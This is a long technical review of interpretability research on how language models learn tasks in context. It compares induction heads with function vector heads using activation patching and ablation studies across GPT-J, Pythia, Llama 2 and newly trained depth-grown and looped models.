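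This explanation does not transfer easily to the 2024 results. Yang and colleagues select induction heads by how much attention they give to the labels in few-shot prompts, rather than by their behaviour on repeated random text, and an FV head could easily meet that definition. Crosbie and Shutova also scored answers differently, comparing only the permitted labels, so a model could not be marked wrong for answering with some other word. Failure to identify the available labels therefore cannot by itself explain the fall from 91.3% to 59.7%.

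All the tasks in the 2024 study are also classification tasks, which a head could solve by copying the right label from the examples. Even if every ablated head were purely an induction head, the results would provide little evidence about tasks whose answers are not in the prompt.

Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge that other mechanisms may contribute alongside induction heads, but their study does not show how much accuracy these two models would lose if the ablation spared every head with a high FV score. Yin and Steinhardt's later comparison does not answer this directly, because their twelve models include neither Llama-3-8B nor InternLM2-20B, and their tasks include SST-2 but none of the letter patterns on which the 2024 ablations did the most damage. Yin and Steinhardt's reading of the earlier results is plausible, but none of the studies described here tested it on the same models and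 tasks.

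## The discovery of function vector heads

In work released in 2023 and published in 2024, Todd and colleagues looked for a signal representing the task itself, which the experiments that credited induction heads had not done. They began with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, 28 layers and 448 attention heads. They ran it on few-shot prompts for antonyms, recorded the residual stream at the last token after layer 12, and averaged the recordings. They then added this average at the same layer while the model processed a new word with no examples. GPT-J gave the word's opposite 24.3% of the time.

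The average evidently carried information about the task, but the test did not show which components had supplied it. The team looked for them among the attention heads, because only these heads move information between positions.

### Scoring each head

The search used activation patching, from intact prompts into corrupted ones.

1. Run the model on 100 prompts for one task, such as naming capitals. Each has ten correct examples and a query that the model answers correctly. Average each head's output at the final token.
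2. Make 25 new prompts for the task and shuffle their labels, so that a prompt might read "Greece: Lima, China: Athens, Peru: Beijing" and so on before it reaches "Egypt".
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt and record the probability of the right answer, "Cairo".
4. Run the same prompt again with one head's output replaced by its average from step 1, and record how much the probability of "Cairo" rises.
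5. Do this for every head, prompt and task, and average the rises for each head.

As a formula,

FV score of head *a* = average over *t* and *p* of [P(*y* | *p*, output of *a* set to āₜ) − P(*y* | *p*)],

where *t* is a task, *p* a shuffled prompt for that task, *y* the right answer and āₜ the head's average output on correct prompts for the task. Todd and colleagues call this quantity the average indirect effect, and Yin and Steinhardt later named it the FV score. For GPT-J, the average covered 18 abstractive tasks, all of which the model could do better than by always giving the most common label.

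In an invented example with two shuffled prompts about capitals, inserting a head's average output raises the probability of the right answer from 0.20 to 0.29 on one prompt and from 0.30 to 0.35 on the other, an average rise of 0.07. If the average rise is 0.03 for antonyms and 0.02 for past tenses, the head's FV score is (0.07 + 0.03 + 0.02) / 3 = 0.04.

No single head comes close to restoring a task on its own. The best head in GPT-J scored about 0.053, and the best in Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored about 0.037.

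Shuffling suits this purpose because it breaks only the link between inputs and outputs, keeping the prompt's layout and set of answers. A head that merely copies capitals can do so with or without shuffling, so its average output should do little to favour Cairo over Lima. However, the score measures one head at a time and only at the final token, so it can miss heads that matter only in combination or that act earlier in the prompt.

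### Building and adding the vector

To make a function vector for a task, Todd and colleagues took the heads with the highest FV scores and summed their average outputs:

function vector for *t* = Σ āₜ, over the top heads.

Every task uses the same heads, but their averages differ between tasks, so each task gets its own vector. The team used ten heads in GPT-J because accuracy on most tasks levelled off at around that number. They used 20 in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and 100 in the 70-billion-parameter version, about 2% of the heads in each model.

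They then added the vector to the residual stream at the final token, about a third of the way through the model:

new total after layer 9 = old total after layer 9 + function vector.

The summed vector was added at layer 9 in GPT-J and at layer 26 in Llama 2 70B, which has 80 layers. It makes sense to sum outputs from different layers because all heads write into the same residual stream, but in normal operation each head writes at its own layer. One of the ten heads used for GPT-J is in layer 24, so its contribution arrives 15 layers early. To check whether this mattered, the team added each head's average output at its own layer instead. On prompts without examples, the results were about the same for most of the six main tasks, worse for translation into French and better for past tenses.

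### Accuracy with the vector added

The six tasks were antonyms, capitalising a word, capitals, English to French, past tenses and plurals. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Model | No examples | No examples, vector added | Shuffled labels | Shuffled labels, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 5.5 | 57.5 | 39.1 | 90.8 |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 6.7 | 57.1 | 32.5 | 90.7 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2 | 83.8 | 52.3 | 96.5 |

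These figures count only queries that the model answered correctly when given ten correct examples. A score of 57.5% therefore means that the vector produced the right answer for 57.5% of the queries GPT-J could answer with examples, and its accuracy on all queries would be somewhat lower. The filter does not seem to have raised the scores much, since repeating the test on GPT-J without it gave very similar results, with slight drops on a few tasks.

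The condition without examples is the harder test because a prompt with shuffled labels still shows what kind of answer to give, and a model can sometimes infer the task from wrong examples. This helps explain why GPT-J scored 39.1% on shuffled-label prompts without an added vector. Averaging the whole residual stream, as in the original antonym test, scored 79.5% with shuffled labels but only 9.5% without examples. The ten heads therefore isolate something that the average of the whole residual stream does not provide.

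The vectors also worked in prompts quite unlike those they came from. Across 20 other prompt layouts without examples, GPT-J averaged 40.0% accuracy with the vector and 6.2% without it. In tests on ordinary sentences, the vector was added at each new token. After a sentence beginning 'The word "x", means', GPT-J produced the antonym of x within five tokens 55.2% of the time, up from 1.5% without the vector. With the French vector, it completed a sentence about the word "daily" with "tous les jours", and sometimes it continued in French after the translated word. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) adds that patching from open-ended prompts into multiple-choice ones identifies the same FV heads.

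Success varied widely by task. In one set of GPT-J runs without examples in the prompt, accuracy with the vector was 83.2% for capitals but 19.7% for past tenses. In tests on a wider set of tasks, the vector had little effect on synonyms, film-review sentiment or matching athletes to their sports.

Results vary even more by model. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested function vectors on 11 word-pair tasks in up to 36 models with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. With settings close to the original ones, the vector reached 90% of the model's five-example accuracy in only 20% of model-task combinations. Trying more heads and different strengths raised this to 52%. In a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the vector for capitals did not work until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, about half the heads in the model.

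Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, found that the standard depth for adding the vector, a third of the way through the model, is a poor choice for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. Some of the failures may therefore come from how researchers add the vector rather than from a lack of task information in the heads. However, Da Silva and colleagues searched all layers and still found many failures.

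### A trigger for later computation

The same vector yields Cairo for Egypt and Damascus for Syria, so it cannot contain the answer to a particular query. Todd and colleagues argue that it triggers a computation in later layers. A simpler explanation would be that it raises the probability of every capital equally, and the model's existing association between Egypt and Cairo then makes Cairo the most likely answer.

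Their best evidence is that the effect of adding a vector drops sharply about two-thirds of the way through the model and is close to zero in the last layers. The residual stream carries an added vector forward, so the vector makes the same direct contribution to the final sum whether it is added at layer 9 or layer 25. If that contribution produced the answer, the choice of layer would hardly matter. A vector added late has few layers left to respond to it, so the drop suggests that the response of the middle layers produces most of the effect.

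Antonyms provide a neater argument. In some models of word meaning, adding a fixed vector to the vector for one word gives the vector for a related word. No fixed vector *v* can do this for opposites, since

big + *v* = small and small + *v* = big

together imply 2*v* = 0. Yet a single function vector makes GPT-J turn many words into their opposites, so the layers after it must treat different words differently. This rules out a simple shift between word vectors, although it doesn't identify the computation that replaces it.

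The team also converted function vectors directly into scores for words, as the model does with its final state. The vector for capitals favoured Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid, which suggests that it simply raises the scores of capitals. To test this, they built new vectors that favoured the same 100 words to the same degree. For capitals, the new vector reached 58.1% accuracy, compared with 83.2% for the original, so boosting a list of cities may account for a good part of the effect. For antonyms, it reached only 4.8%, compared with 48.2%. Matching the scores of all the words in the vocabulary raised accuracy to 39.6% for antonyms but lowered it to 29.0% for capitals.

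Results for individual queries also suggest that the vector does not boost all candidate answers equally. When the query was Syria, adding the vector raised the log-probability of "Damascus" by 4.9 and that of "London" by 2.2. The antonym vector likewise favoured plausible opposites of the query word over words related to opposition in general.

Later work on newer models gives this reading some support. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, built vectors from differences between whole hidden states and found that some made the model perform a task with over 90% accuracy, even though they decoded to an incoherent list of words. Small models may behave differently. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, added a variant of the capitals vector to GPT-2 small, and the model named a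 capital for all 120 test queries but almost never the right one.

### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson made a closely related discovery at about the same time. Their paper, *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023), proposed that a model first compresses the examples into a single vector and then applies the rule in that vector to the query. To separate these two stages, they ended a few-shot prompt with an irrelevant query, such as "Plum →", and copied the entire hidden state (the residual stream) at the arrow after some intermediate layer. They then gave the model a real query with no examples, such as "Egypt →", and overwrote the state at its arrow with the copy. The later layers still had access to "Egypt" at its own position, but information about the task could come only from the copied state.

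Across 18 tasks and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, copying the state kept about 80–90% of normal few-shot accuracy. Without it, the models reached only 10–20%. GPT-J, for example, named 72% of capitals correctly with the copied state, 80% with examples and 19% with neither. The method did badly on some tasks, such as English-to-Spanish translation in the smallest Pythia model, where accuracy was 26% with the copied state and 76% with examples.

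Overwriting a state and adding to it are different interventions. Da Silva and colleagues put both in one equation:

new state = α · old state + λ · vector.

A function vector is added to the existing state (α = 1), while a task vector replaces it (α = 0). In both cases λ is normally 1. The task vector contains everything that heads and perceptrons have written at the arrow by that layer, including traces of the irrelevant query. It can show at which layers the task information is available, but the comparison with induction heads requires knowing which heads supply that information, and only the head-by-head search shows this. Task vectors are no more reliable across models than function vectors. In tests by Da Silva and colleagues, they reached 90% of five-example accuracy in 35% of combinations.

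One of Hendel and colleagues' experiments comes closer to testing what a model relies on when examples are present. They gave a model examples of one task and replaced the state at the arrow, the last token of the prompt, with the task vector for another. When the examples put verbs into the past tense and the vector was for "-ing" forms, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. In two similar tests, it did the vector's task 77% and 78% of the time. The later layers could still have used the examples, but mostly did not. This is good evidence that the state at the last token matters in ordinary few-shot prompts, but because the experiment replaced the whole state, it doesn't show which heads are responsible.

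### A pattern shared with induction heads

At the end of a few-shot prompt, the top ten heads in GPT-J attend mostly to the example outputs, as induction heads would. Repeated random tokens distinguish induction heads from other heads better, because they contain no task. Todd and colleagues used such tokens to measure every head's prefix-matching score. Three of the top ten scored fairly high, at 0.49, 0.56 and 0.31, but several others showed no induction pattern, even though they attended to the outputs in few-shot prompts. Some heads outside the top ten had high scores but little effect on the task. The team concluded that induction heads play some part in forming function vectors, alongside heads of another kind.

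Three of the ten heads summed to form GPT-J's function vector behave at least partly like induction heads. This makes the two types of head harder to compare, because the vector's success does not show how much those three and the other seven each contribute.

### Sufficient but not shown to be necessary

Adding a function vector shows that, in some models and for some tasks, the output of certain heads is enough to make the model perform the task. It does not show that the model needs those heads, since other heads might also convey the task.

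There is direct evidence that different heads can convey a task to the model when it is described in instructions rather than shown through examples. Davidson and colleagues applied the same search to written instructions, such as "Map a country to its capital city", using text unrelated to the task in place of shuffled labels. In their best models, vectors from the instructions raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% on prompts with neither instructions nor examples. The top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for examples had only seven in common in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models and four in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models.

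The same thing can happen when both vectors come from examples. In Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, Adler and colleagues compared the ten heads with the highest FV scores for a task with the ten whose average output on the task differed most from their typical output at the same token. For antonyms, only two heads were on both lists. Summing the average outputs of the heads with the highest FV scores gave 57% accuracy on prompts without examples, and summing those of the other set gave 79%. For capitals, the heads with the highest FV scores gave 91% and the other set gave 1%. Ranking heads by FV score is therefore not the only way to find a sufficient set, and it doesn't always find the best one. Since two mostly different sets worked for antonyms, the sufficiency of a set is little evidence that the model needs those particular heads.

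To test whether heads are necessary, researchers have to remove them from a model that has been given proper examples. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) did this for a different set of heads, which patching had linked to an abstract rule-induction task. Ablating the highest-scoring heads quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. Ablating the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers had the same effect only after almost every head in the model had been removed. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) ran the corresponding test on FV heads and compared them with induction heads.

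## Comparing the two kinds of head by ablation in twelve models

Earlier ablation studies had tested one kind of head at a time. Yin and Steinhardt (ICML 2025) scored every head in twelve models both as an induction head and as a function vector head. They ablated the top heads of each kind separately and compared how much performance fell on the same tasks.

### Models, rankings and tasks

Seven of the twelve models are Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four are GPT-2 models with 117 million to 1.6 billion parameters, and one is Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Yin and Steinhardt ranked each model's heads by induction score and, separately, by FV score. Following Todd and colleagues, they treated the top 2% of each ranking as the model's induction heads and FV heads.

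Testing the heads on the same few-shot tasks used to compute FV scores would have given FV heads an unfair advantage. Yin and Steinhardt therefore randomly split 37 tasks from Todd and colleagues, using 26 to score the heads and 11 for the ablations. They added eight new test tasks. Four are variations on the old ones, such as capitalising the second letter of a word, and four are "binding" tasks, in which the model has to track which property belongs to which thing. The resulting 19 test tasks range from English-to-German translation to picking the first word in a list of five.

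They then mean-ablated the top heads in each ranking, from 1% to 20% of all heads, and compared the results with the intact model and with random ablations.

### Separate heads with related scores

In seven of the twelve models, no head was in the top 2% of both rankings. In the other five, the two top-2% groups shared 5–15% of their heads. In a model with 1,024 heads, the top 2% is 20 heads, so that overlap is one to three heads. If the two rankings were unrelated, their top 20s would share 0.4 heads on average (20 × 20 / 1,024).

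In the smallest models, a lack of overlap is weak evidence that induction heads and function vector heads are distinct, because each group contains so few heads. Pythia 70M has 48 heads, so its top 2% is a single head. GPT-2 small, Pythia 160M and Pythia 1B have 128 or 144 heads each, so their top 2% is about three heads. One shared head out of three would be an overlap of 33%, so these four models must be among the seven with no overlap. The larger models provide better evidence, because each group has 8 to 24 heads and the two groups still share few or none.

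Yin and Steinhardt also report that FV heads generally sit in slightly deeper layers than induction heads, but the tendency is weak. In the statistical tests printed under their location plots, the difference in average layer reached a p-value of 0.05 or less in only three models: GPT-2 small, Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M. The p-value was 0.68 in Pythia 6.9B, and in GPT-2 Large and Llama 2 the induction heads were deeper on average. Depth is therefore poor evidence that FV heads perform a more abstract computation, an interpretation that Yin and Steinhardt themselves call speculative.

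Few heads ranked at the top by both scores, but the scores were related. In most models, the FV heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile by induction score, and the induction heads were at around the same level by FV score. These percentiles can overstate how specialised a head is, because most heads score low on both measures and a modest score is higher than 90% of them. The relationship is still strong enough to distort the results of an ablation.

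### What a plain ablation removes

Consider again a model with 1,024 heads, 20 of which are FV heads. A head at the 95th percentile of induction scores ranks about 51st by induction, and a head at the 90th percentile ranks about 102nd. If the FV heads are mostly in this range, the number that an induction ablation removes by accident depends on its size:

- Ablating the top 1% by induction score (10 heads) would miss nearly all of them.
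- Ablating the top 10% (102 heads) would remove many of them.
- Ablating the top 20% (205 heads) would remove most of them, whereas 205 heads drawn at random would include only about four.

A large drop in accuracy after the 20% ablation could therefore come from the induction heads or from the FV heads removed with them.

Yin and Steinhardt's solution, ablation with exclusion, spares the top 2% of heads of the other kind. To ablate 205 heads by induction score, the experimenter goes down the induction ranking but skips the top 20 FV heads. If 16 of these rank among the first 205, the experimenter ablates the next 16 eligible heads instead, so the model still loses 205 heads but keeps all 20 FV heads. An FV ablation with exclusion spares the top 20 induction heads in the same way.

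Exclusion protects only the top 2% of heads, so it separates the strongest heads of each kind but does not remove all overlap between the two kinds. The head ranked 21st by FV score can still be removed in an induction ablation, even if its score is almost the same as that of the 20th. An FV head that ranks 60th by induction score can also be removed in an FV ablation.

Exclusion also changes nothing when up to 2% of heads are ablated in the seven models without overlap, since there are no shared heads to skip. In those models, it can matter only in larger ablations, where it protects FV heads with fairly high induction scores. Yin and Steinhardt describe these as both induction and FV heads, which makes this somewhat less clear.

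### Few-shot accuracy

When the ablations included heads that belonged to both sets, ablating FV heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than ablating induction heads, and the gap was larger in bigger models. Ablating induction heads still lowered accuracy more than ablating random heads. The effects of the two ablations converged as more heads were ablated, as one would expect if they increasingly removed the same heads.

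With exclusion, ablating induction heads did about as much damage as ablating random heads in the models with more than a billion parameters. Ablating FV heads was still clearly harmful, even with the top induction heads intact. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that a model can perform few-shot tasks reasonably well without its induction heads as long as it keeps its top FV heads.

The paper presents these results as curves, without tables, so the values given here are approximate readings from the plots. Pythia 6.9B answered about 50% of the test queries correctly when intact. FV ablation lowered accuracy the most, to about 20%.

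The plots for Llama 2 suggest that exclusion can matter for the FV ablation too. The intact model scored about 60%. After ablation, accuracy fell as low as about 20% without exclusion, but never below 30% with it. Some of the heads that exclusion left intact therefore seem to contribute to few-shot accuracy. They may be heads that act as both induction and FV heads, or induction heads that help when many FV heads are missing. The curves alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

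### How much depends on model size

In Pythia 70M, the two ablations had similar effects. Yin and Steinhardt take this as evidence that FV heads matter more in larger models, and note that FV heads may not emerge at all in a model this small. The next table shows some reasons for caution. Its two right-hand columns give the highest value marked on the scale of the relevant plots, so the true peak may be somewhat higher. "Shared by both lists" is the share of heads that were in both the induction and FV ablations, without exclusion.

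| Model | Heads | Heads in top 2% | Intact accuracy (%) | Shared by both lists, at most (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 48 | 1 | 10 | 75 |
| GPT-2 small (117M) | 144 | 3 | 30 | 40 |
| Pythia 160M | 144 | 3 | 30 | 40 |
| GPT-2 Medium (345M) | 384 | 8 | 30 | 30 |
| Pythia 410M | 384 | 8 | 40 | 30 |
| GPT-2 Large (774M) | 720 | 14 | 30 | 30 |
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 3 | 50 | 40 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 384 | 8 | 50 | 30 |
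| GPT-2 XL (1.6B) | 1,200 | 24 | 40 | 30 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1,024 | 20 | 50 | 25 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1,024 | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 1,024 | 20 | 60 | 25 |

In Pythia 70M, the largest ablations each removed about ten heads, and the two lists probably shared at least seven. Two ablations that remove mostly the same heads will have similar effects whatever those heads do. Exclusion hardly helps in this model because it protects only one head of each kind.

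Pythia 70M also had low accuracy before ablation, averaging about 10% across the 19 tasks. On five of them, including both translation tasks, it never got above a few per cent. Ablation cannot show which heads matter for a task that the intact model cannot do.

The same problem affects the trend across the other models, though less severely. The two lists overlap less in larger models, so comparing them would show a larger difference in those models even if the role of each kind of head stayed the same. In the largest models, the overlap is close to the 20% expected by chance for two lists that each contain a fifth of all heads. The finding about which heads matter in models above a billion parameters doesn't depend on this trend, so it has stronger support than the claim that the balance between the two mechanisms shifts as models grow.

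### The reverse order on token-loss difference

Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablations with exclusion and measured the token-loss difference on 10,000 texts from the Pile, a large collection of varied writing. In the smallest models, neither ablation had much more effect than removing random heads. In models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads changed the token-loss difference more than ablating FV heads, though the gap was smaller in larger models.

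The reversal shows that the ablated induction heads had a function. The models seem to use them to predict ordinary text, even the models whose few-shot accuracy hardly depended on them. This makes it less likely that the induction score simply picked out unimportant heads.

The token-loss difference is a fragile measure under heavy ablation. Olsson and colleagues found that damaging a model's ordinary predictions can raise it. In Llama 2, it could also fall sharply. The plot's scale extends down to about −2, so after at least one of the ablations, the model typically gave the correct token at position 500 only about a seventh of the probability it gave the correct token at position 50. This looks more like a general breakdown on longer text than the loss of one skill. The contrast between the two measures is convincing because it appears across many models, but the exact size of an effect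 on token-loss difference is hard to interpret.

### Explaining the earlier results

Yin and Steinhardt give three reasons why earlier work credited induction heads:

1. Some studies measured token-loss difference, which depends more on induction heads than few-shot accuracy does. They consider this the most important reason.
2. Ablation studies did not control for the correlation between the two scores, so they may have blamed induction heads for the loss of FV heads.
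3. Some studies used small models, where the difference between the two kinds is less pronounced.

Measure and scale together account for most of the apparent conflict with the 2022 study by Olsson and colleagues.

The results of *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* are harder to explain. Crosbie and Shutova measured few-shot accuracy in models larger than any of these twelve, so neither the choice of metric nor model size explains their results, and the confound is the only remaining explanation.

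The accidental removal of FV heads may not be enough to explain the damage from ablating induction heads. Crosbie and Shutova's smaller ablation removed only about ten heads from Llama-3-8B, yet it greatly reduced performance on the letter-repetition task. In Yin and Steinhardt's models with 1,024 heads, at most about three of the top 20 induction heads were also among the top 20 FV heads. If Llama-3-8B is similar, the smaller ablation removed at most about three of its top FV heads, and possibly none. Only a much larger ablation would be likely to remove most of them by accident.

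Several explanations could reconcile the two studies. The overlap may be greater in Llama-3-8B, or the few shared heads may be unusually important. The ablated induction heads may also carry some task information without reaching the top 2% by FV score, since induction heads typically rank around the 90th to 95th percentile on that measure. Or induction itself may matter for these particular tasks, whose labels a model can copy from the examples. An average over 19 other tasks could easily hide this.

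### An uneven way of choosing heads

The way the heads are ranked favors FV heads in this comparison. A head gets a high FV score by raising the probability of correct few-shot answers, and the ablation tests whether few-shot answers get worse without it. A head gets a high induction score by attending in a certain way to random tokens, which need not have anything to do with few-shot tasks. We should therefore expect ablating FV heads to reduce few-shot accuracy more than ablating induction heads.

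The use of separate test tasks answers part of this objection. The heads that scored well on 26 tasks also mattered for 19 others, so the ranking did not merely pick out heads that handle, say, antonyms. However, some of the test tasks closely resemble scoring tasks. The test tasks include translating English to German and picking the first word in a list, while the scoring tasks include translating English to French and Spanish and picking the last word. The binding tasks are a stronger test because they do not closely resemble any scoring task.

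The paper is also inconsistent about which tasks it used for scoring. Its description of the ablations splits the tasks into 26 and 11, but an earlier passage describes the FV score as an average over all 37. If the ablations used scores from all 37, the eight added tasks were the only ones not used to rank the heads.

A second reply to the objection is that the result was not guaranteed. Removing the FV heads might have made little difference if the model had several other ways of conveying the task. This was plausible because, for antonyms in Gemma-2-2B, two mostly different sets of heads could each supply a working function vector.

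The FV score also gives some information about what the heads do. It uses a head's average output for a task, which cannot contain the answer to a particular query, so heads that score well must provide information useful for the task in general. The finding is therefore more than a tautology, although it does not show how the heads obtain that information or whether they all do so in the same way.

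The objection applies more strongly to the negative conclusion. Tests on repeated random tokens can detect only heads that match a token with an earlier copy of itself. A head that matches tokens by meaning could use the same kind of mechanism and still get a low induction score.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) describes heads of roughly this sort in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The prompts label sentences with invented words, such as "foo" after pleasant experiences and "bar" after unpleasant ones. About twenty heads in the middle layers record the class of each sentence at the label that follows it. When the model reaches the query, about ninety heads in the upper layers compare the query's class with these records and copy the matching label. The paper describes these ninety as, in effect, induction heads that match by class.

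Random tokens have no such classes, so an induction score may fail to identify these heads. The FV score may miss them too. A head that copies "foo" for some queries and "bar" for others has an average output that favours neither. The copying is also spread over many heads, none of which contributes more than 0.2 to the log-probability of the answer, so no single head would stand out. If the models in the 2025 comparison contain similar heads, ablating heads by induction score could leave many of them in place and make this kind of copying look unnecessary.

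This possibility applies mainly to classification tasks, where the right label is already in the prompt. It does not obviously explain how a model names a capital that none of the examples mention. It also does not undermine the result for ordinary induction heads, but it limits the conclusion to heads that meet the experiment's definition, which is that they show the induction pattern on repeated text.

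### Heads that do both jobs

Exclusion omits from both ablations any head that ranks in the top 2% on both measures. The ablations therefore compare FV heads that lack a very strong induction pattern with induction heads that lack a very strong FV effect. The paper does not ablate the shared heads separately, so it does not establish how much they contribute.

Suppose a head finds the labels in the examples by induction and then writes a vector that identifies the task. Yin and Steinhardt would attribute its contribution to the FV side, because the damage from ablating induction heads disappears when this head is spared. But induction could reasonably be called essential to how the model obtains the task information. Their finding that many FV heads behaved like induction heads earlier in training gives some reason to think such heads exist.

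Few heads are shared between the two kinds, at most about three in the models with 1,024 heads, and removing FV heads still hurts performance when the shared heads are kept. The shared heads therefore cannot fully explain why FV heads matter, but they could account for a meaningful part of what induction heads contribute.

The random control introduces a smaller bias. With exclusion, ablating 205 induction heads removes none of the 20 FV heads, whereas ablating 205 heads drawn from the whole model would remove about four. The paper describes the control only as randomly sampled heads, so the random ablation may also remove FV heads. If it does, equal losses from the two ablations would mean that the induction heads contribute somewhat more than the average non-FV head. The bias should be slight in small ablations, since 51 random heads would include only one FV head on average.

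### FV scores across models

FV scores do not grow with model size, though one might expect them to if FV heads become more important in larger models. The highest scores, up to about 0.12, occur in Pythia 1B and Pythia 1.4B. Pythia 6.9B reaches about 0.05, and no head in Llama 2 scores above 0.02. Induction scores are similar at all sizes.

Yin and Steinhardt suggest that FV heads may be stronger in models whose heads are large relative to the whole model. Each head in Pythia 1B works with vectors of 256 numbers, compared with 64 to 80 in most models of a similar size. This remains a guess, because there are so few models and no experiment varies head size on its own.

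Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the low scores in Llama 2 may reflect its architecture. Todd and colleagues' measurements make this less likely, because their best head in the same 7-billion-parameter model scored about 0.047, only slightly below the best in GPT-J. They averaged only over abstractive tasks that the model could do, while Yin and Steinhardt also included extractive tasks, but this difference cannot easily explain the whole gap between the two studies' Llama 2 scores. Of Yin and Steinhardt's 26 scoring tasks, 16 are abstractive, so even if the other 10 contributed nothing, a score of 0.047 would fall only to about 0.029 (0.047 × 16/26).

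Heads with low individual scores can still have a substantial effect together. Yin and Steinhardt built function vectors from the top 2% of heads and added them to prompts with shuffled labels. This recovered most of the accuracy lost through shuffling in Llama 2 and every other model except Pythia 2.8B. Pythia 2.8B has higher FV scores than Llama 2, yet its vector did not work well. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that its small heads are the reason. The depth at which they added the vector may also have mattered, because they used a point a third of the way through every model, and later work found that this depth does not suit all models.

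FV scores are useful for ranking heads within a model but unreliable for comparing models. The ablations use only the ranking. If a model's scores are low overall, its ranking could still be noisier, because small differences between heads would decide which ones count as FV heads. That noise would tend to weaken the effect of ablating FV heads, so it is unlikely to explain the main result.

### Other ways of ablating and controlling for layer

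Replacing a head's output with zeros or with another head's output gave the same pattern as mean ablation in Pythia 160M, 1B and 6.9B, both with and without exclusion. The three methods disturb a model in different ways, so the pattern is unlikely to be an artefact of averaging.

The control for layer is less complete. Yin and Steinhardt sampled random heads from one chosen layer at a time and plotted the results for layers 5 to 14. If the layer had too few heads, they ablated all of it and drew the rest from other layers. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, a 3% ablation (31 heads) would fit within the chosen layer. A 20% ablation would include 173 heads from other layers and only 32 from the chosen one, so it would be close to an ordinary random ablation. A layer-matched control like Crosbie and Shutova's would have been more informative.

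However, layer position poorly explains the difference between the two kinds of head in the largest models. The FV and induction heads in Pythia 6.9B and Llama 2 are at similar average depths, so ablating them should disturb similar parts of the model. In 2026, Kapl and colleagues ablated both kinds of head in newly trained models and also found that FV heads remain important for few-shot performance.

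## Repeating the comparison in dense, depth-grown and looped models

All twelve models in the 2025 comparison have the standard design, in which every layer has its own weights and exists from the start of training. To study how attention heads develop in models that reuse layers, Kapl and colleagues trained new models and ran nearly the same ablations on them. Their study, published in October 2026, is the fullest repetition of the comparison to date.

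### Three ways to reach 36 layers

The main experiment compares three models of about 3 billion parameters. The dense model is the standard design, with 36 separate layers trained together from scratch.

The depth-grown model starts with four layers. At intervals during training, Kapl and colleagues duplicate the four middle layers and insert the copies. An eight-layer model then becomes a twelve-layer one:

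1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 → 1 2 3 4 5 6 3 4 5 6 7 8,

where each number shows which old layer supplied the weights. After that, the copies train separately and can drift apart. Eight such steps take the model from 4 layers to 36. It has its full depth for only about the last 31% of training steps, which saves an estimated 26% of the computing. This way of choosing layers to duplicate comes from *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025). That paper also found that grown models depend more on their late layers than dense models do.

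The looped model has ten ordinary layers, a block of eight layers that it runs twice, and ten more ordinary layers. It therefore runs 36 layers with 28 sets of weights, or about 2.45 billion parameters.

Growing a model's depth and looping its layers seem to produce similar computations. In *From Growing to Looping*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026) took a depth-grown model trained without looping and ran its middle layers more than once. This improved its accuracy on some simple reasoning tasks by up to a factor of two.

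All three 3B models were trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. Their general ability is similar, as the table shows. MMLU is a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects.

| Model | Layers run | Separate layers | Nine multiple-choice tasks (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 36 | 36 | 61.3 | 39.2 |
| Grown | 36 | 36 | 62.9 | 39.3 |
| Looped | 36 | 28 | 60.5 | 38.3 |

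### The ablation set-up

Each 3B model has 576 heads, so the top 2% is about 12. In the looped model, each pass through a shared head counts as a separate head. An experimenter can disable a shared head on the first pass and leave it working on the second.

Kapl and colleagues scored FV heads on 29 tasks and tested the ablations on 19 others, with ten examples per prompt. They replaced the outputs of 1–20% of heads with averages. When ablating one kind of head, they spared the top 2% of the other kind, as Yin and Steinhardt had done. They measured performance with F1 instead of accuracy because F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. If the right answer is "New Zealand dollar" and the model answers "dollar", its one word is correct but two are missing, so F1 is 0.5.

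The few-shot ablations changed a head's output only at the last token of the prompt and at the generated tokens, so they left intact anything an induction head did earlier in the prompt. The FV score also measures a head's effect at the last token, which means the ablations began at the same position used to rank FV heads. This could make induction heads look less important for few-shot tasks than they are. The token-loss difference doesn't have this problem, because the team ablated heads at every position in 10,000 texts to measure it.

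### The 2025 result held, but the balance shifted

In all three 3B models, ablating FV heads hurt few-shot performance more than ablating induction heads did, while ablating induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more. Both parts of the 2025 result therefore held in a new model family, trained on different data by a different group.

The grown and looped models nevertheless relied more on induction heads than the dense model did. In the larger ablations, removing these heads lowered both few-shot performance and the token-loss difference more in the two models that reuse layers than in the dense model. Kapl and colleagues show these effects only as curves, so the direction of the shift is clearer than its size.

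The models that relied more on induction heads did not perform worse on few-shot tasks. By the end of training, the intact grown model did better than the dense model on the 19 tasks, and the looped model did about as well as the dense one. With eight worked examples in the prompt, the grown model scored about 7 percentage points higher than the dense model on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems.

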